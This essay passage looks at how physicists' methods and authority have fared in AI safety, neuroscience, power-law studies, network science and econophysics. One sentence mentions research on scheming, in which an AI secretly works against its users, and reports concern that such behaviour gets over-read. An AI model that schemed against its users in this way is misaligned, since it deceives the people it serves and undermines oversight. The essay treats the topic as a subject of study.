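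The physicists of 1955 could also point to two destroyed cities and to people made ill by fallout. Their audience doubted whether governments could agree on controls, but hardly anyone doubted that the bombs worked. People who warn about superintelligence have to argue that the danger is real as well as argue for a remedy.

### How arguments gain credit in AI safety

No study seems to have measured how much physics training, or a physicist's signature, adds to the credibility of an argument about AI risk. An experiment could show people the same argument attributed to a physicist, to an economist or to no one. Without such evidence, the claim that these arguments succeeded because physicists made them is plausible but untested.

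*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that several overlapping groups have merged into one AI safety community with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It traces these groups to effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. It does not list physics among their origins. The paper examines web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and contends that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might encounter the arguments in a reading group, take a job because of them, and then write papers that the next reading group discusses.

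Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the risks of such a loop. Researchers often share funders, offices and friends, and many publish first on LessWrong. Full membership of its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, requires the trust of existing members. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024.

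That funder used to be called Open Philanthropy, and Carlsmith, Cotra, Roodman and Davidson wrote their forecasts while working there. They read one another's drafts and built on one another's models, so when their conclusions agree, that is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasters.

Transformer also reports that a group of researchers is worried about research on scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its users. They fear that people who already expect AI to turn against its makers may read too much into a chatbot's behaviour, as some scientists who taught sign language to apes in the 1970s did with the animals' signs.

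The evidence for insularity comes mostly from interviews and description, and the responses to physics-style arguments are some evidence against it. DaemonicSigil and Byrnes criticized Cannell's estimates of brain efficiency in detail on LessWrong, and titotal found the faults in the *AI 2027* code within weeks of its release. Few journals would have been as quick or as thorough. But these critics were volunteers who happened to be interested, and a forum has no editor responsible for finding a specialist to check every influential calculation.

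### Nerves and memories

Methods from physics have been very successful in the study of nerves. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, two Cambridge physiologists who knew a good deal of physics, described a nerve fibre as an electrical circuit:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt}=I-g_{\text{Na}}m^{3}h\,(V-E_{\text{Na}})-g_{\text{K}}n^{4}(V-E_{\text{K}})-g_{L}(V-E_{L}).$$

*V* is the voltage across the fibre's membrane, *C* measures how much charge the membrane stores, and *I* is the current the experimenter puts in. The other terms are currents of sodium, potassium and other ions. Each *g* measures how easily one kind of ion can cross the membrane, and each *E* is the voltage at which that ion's flow stops. The quantities *m*, *h* and *n* lie between 0 and 1 and change with the voltage, like gates that open and close.

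An older theory held that a nerve impulse was a brief breakdown of the membrane that let all ions through, which would raise the voltage only to about zero. Hodgkin and Huxley measured the voltage inside the giant nerve fibre of a squid and found that it rose well past zero, which ruled the theory out. They then held the voltage fixed with an electronic circuit, measured the sodium and potassium currents separately, and fitted the gates to those measurements. When they used the equations to calculate what would happen in a fibre whose voltage was free to change, they got an impulse travelling at 18.8 metres a second. The measured speed, which they hadn't used in the fit, was 21.2.

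John Hopfield, a physicist who had spent several years attending neuroscientists' meetings, took more from statistical mechanics. In 1982 he described a network of simple neurons, each with a state *s* of +1 or −1, and gave the whole network an energy:

$$E=-\tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j}w_{ij}\,s_i s_j.$$

Here *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the strength of the connection between neurons *i* and *j*. Each neuron in turn adds up the signals it receives and sets its state to the sign of the total. If the total is *h* and the neuron flips, the energy falls by 2|*h*|, so the energy never rises and the network must settle. If the connections place memories at energy minima, the network will usually restore a damaged memory to its complete form. Hopfield's simulations suggested that a network could store about 0.15 memories per neuron before recall broke down, and in 1985 three physicists calculated a limit of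 0.138.

Real nerve connections aren't symmetric like those in Hopfield's model, so the model is a better theory of a memory device than of a brain. But it led to Geoffrey Hinton's Boltzmann machine, which *Is AI Physical?* describes as extending the model by adding chance. Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

### Power laws without tests

Physicists had less success when they looked for power laws in data that other people had collected. The scaling laws for AI relate two measured quantities. Many other claimed power laws describe how often events of different sizes happen, such as earthquakes or wars. Above some minimum size *x*<sub>min</sub>, the chance that an event is at least as large as *x* is then

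$$P(x)=\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha-1)}.$$

For decades researchers plotted their data on logarithmic axes and concluded that it followed a power law if the points seemed to form a straight line. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) showed in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that this method can be badly wrong. They generated 10,000 numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. Fitting a straight line to the histogram gave an exponent of 1.5, while a standard statistical method gave 2.49. With the true exponent, about one event in 32,000 is at least a thousand times the minimum size. A forecaster using 1.5 would expect one in 32, and so would predict catastrophes of that size a thousand times too often.

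Clauset and colleagues then tested 24 data sets that people had said followed power laws. They asked whether a power law could plausibly have produced the data, and whether another curve would fit as well. They ruled out a power law for seven, including earthquakes, forest fires and the wealth of the richest Americans. Of the other 17, the case for a power law was truly convincing only for the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. Most of the rest could as easily have been log-normal, a distribution that arises when many random factors multiply.

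In 2012 Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter questioned how useful power laws were. According to Physics World's *Pondering the power law*, physicists had learned from phase transitions that very different systems with the same exponent can share the same underlying behaviour, and they expected this elsewhere. But many mechanisms can produce the same exponent. Stumpf and Porter also wrote, citing Clauset and colleagues, that the overwhelming majority of reported power laws had failed statistical tests. Robin Hanson objected in *Rah Power Laws* that this overstated the result. He was right, because 17 of the 24 reported power laws that Clauset's team examined had passed the first test, though passing means only that the data don't rule out a power law.

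A common rule of thumb is that evidence for a power law should include a straight line over at least two powers of ten on both axes. Kaplan's law for computing covered eight powers of ten in compute, but with an exponent of 0.05, the loss changed by a factor of only 10<sup>0.4</sup>, or 2.5. Researchers can measure loss precisely and repeat the experiment, so they need less range than somebody counting wars. Even so, other formulas can also fit a curve that falls by a factor of 2.5, which is how one without a minimum loss could fit so well.

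### Scale-free networks

In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed a power law for networks, after finding that in three of them, including part of the web, the share of points with *k* links fell as a power of *k*. They called such networks scale-free and argued that the pattern arises as networks grow, because new points tend to link to points that already have many links. Within a few years researchers had reported the pattern in cells, power grids and friendships.

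Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 927 network data sets for scale-free structure. Only 4 per cent met their strictest standard, and 43 per cent showed no evidence of it. A log-normal curve fitted at least as well as a power law in 88 per cent. No social network showed strong evidence of scale-free structure.

Defenders of the scale-free idea answered that it applies to networks as they grow without limit, so a finite network might fail the test by accident. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) compared each network with smaller samples of itself and reported that many changed with size as a truncated power law should. In *Rare and everywhere*, Holme (2019) thinks both versions of the idea are useful if people distinguish them, but points out that testing the defenders' version means working out how a network grew, which is impossible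 if nobody recorded it. The dispute was still going on in 2026, when *Activity constraints and the emergence of non-scale-free networks* called Broido and Clauset's categories contested.

According to a famous theorem, even a barely infectious disease can reach a large share of the population in a scale-free network with an exponent below three, but the theorem holds only for infinite networks. A health official who applied it to a town would be assuming that the town's contacts follow a power law and that its size doesn't matter. The second assumption is false.

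### Physicists among the economists

Philip Anderson, who wrote "More Is Different", helped organise a meeting of physicists and economists in Santa Fe in 1987. Econophysics, the field that grew from it, had a real puzzle to work on. Bouchaud (2019), in *Econophysics*, notes that share prices move by about 2 per cent a day and that news explains only a small part of that movement.

One of the best results in econophysics shows what physics could add to finance. Investors who want to spread their risk need to know which shares rise and fall together. With 406 shares there are 82,215 pairs, and five years of daily prices supply only six or seven data points for each. In 1999 Bouchaud and three colleagues used random matrix theory, which physicists had developed to study atomic nuclei, to calculate the patterns that chance alone would produce. When they compared the real data with this baseline,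 about 94 per cent of the patterns were no different from noise.

Much of econophysics was weaker. In 2006 Mauro Gallegati and three other economists, all sympathetic to the field, complained that econophysicists ignored earlier economics, resisted rigorous statistics, expected universal laws everywhere and borrowed unsuitable models. Some of those models treated money like the energy of a gas, which molecules exchange when they collide but never create. In such a model, people swap random sums while the total stays fixed, and the share who end up with more than three times the average is *e*<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5 per cent. But the model leaves out production, the source of most income in an industrial economy.

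In *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, McCauley agreed that money isn't conserved, since banks create it through credit, but said that most of the leading groups had never assumed it was. He conceded that physicists often expected universal exponents without good reason. But he refused to take guidance from economics textbooks, because he thought their theories had failed their own tests.

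In *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?* (2007), Cosma Shalizi, who had left physics for statistics, blamed the field's weaknesses on physicists' training. He wrote that theorists seldom analyse real data, and that anyone dissatisfied with a simulation can run it for longer. They had also learned from studying phase transitions that details don't matter. His example was the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose 0 or 1 and those in the smaller group win. Physicists wrote a huge number of papers about it and applied it to financial markets. Apparently none of them had compared its players with the people in experiments on decision-making, who choose quite differently. Bouchaud counts the game among the field's most successful models, because he uses it only to illustrate how competition can produce complicated behaviour.

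Economists were imitating physics long before physicists entered their field. Lo and Mueller (2010), in *WARNING*, call this "physics envy" and say it sometimes gave a false sense of mathematical precision. They distinguish uncertainty that more data can turn into known odds, uncertainty that data can only partly reduce, and uncertainty that no data can reduce. They argue that when quantitative models in economics fail, it is almost always because someone applied a method suited to one kind of uncertainty to a problem involving another. They still welcomed work by physicists with long experience of real markets, such as Bouchaud. *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?* (2017) likewise defends one model of crashes borrowed from the physics of phase transitions, without defending the whole field.

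After thirty years, Bouchaud judged that econophysics had produced many papers, few of them very good and too many very bad, and had had very little effect on mainstream economics. Ormerod (2016), in *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"*, found that weak statistics and neglect of the economics literature were still holding the field back. Bouchaud also blames economists for insisting for years on theories that left physicists little to discuss, and he wants universities to teach physics and economics together.

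### What made the difference

Hodgkin and Huxley used formulas from physics, and so did the physicists who modelled markets as minority games. Hodgkin and Huxley had worked on nerves for years, could control what they measured, and had an older theory that their measurements could refute. The physicists who modelled markets had plenty of mathematics but no comparable test, and they didn't ask the psychologists who had already run the experiments.

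By this standard, AI research should suit physicists well. A reader commenting on *Is AI Physical?* points out that neuroscientists can't read the strength of every connection in a brain, whereas AI researchers can read and change every parameter in a network. They can also retrain a network with one thing changed, as the teams who corrected Kaplan's exponent did. But forecasting how companies and governments will behave is closer to economics, where nobody can rerun the experiment and people change their plans when they hear the forecast.

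### The same training, different conclusions

Keith Burnett of the Institute of Physics wrote Physics World's *What role should physicists play in AI safety?* for the first international summit on AI safety, in November 2023. He believed physicists could make a special contribution because they had used AI on sensitive problems such as the design of fusion reactors, where it matters whether anyone can explain what an algorithm does. But he saw a clear danger that only people who could afford AI would benefit from it, and he wanted as many people as possible to have access.

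Aguirre and Tegmark fear the technology itself. When their institute called for a ban on superintelligence, SpaceDaily quoted Aguirre as saying that the companies' race towards it was "wildly out of step with what the public wants". Hopfield signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Amodei and Kaplan think the danger is serious but build the systems anyway, while Verdon wants everyone to build them faster. All of them learned the same mechanics and thermodynamics, but they disagree about questions a physics degree doesn't cover: how companies will behave, whether governments can enforce a ban, and how well anyone can control a machine cleverer than its makers.
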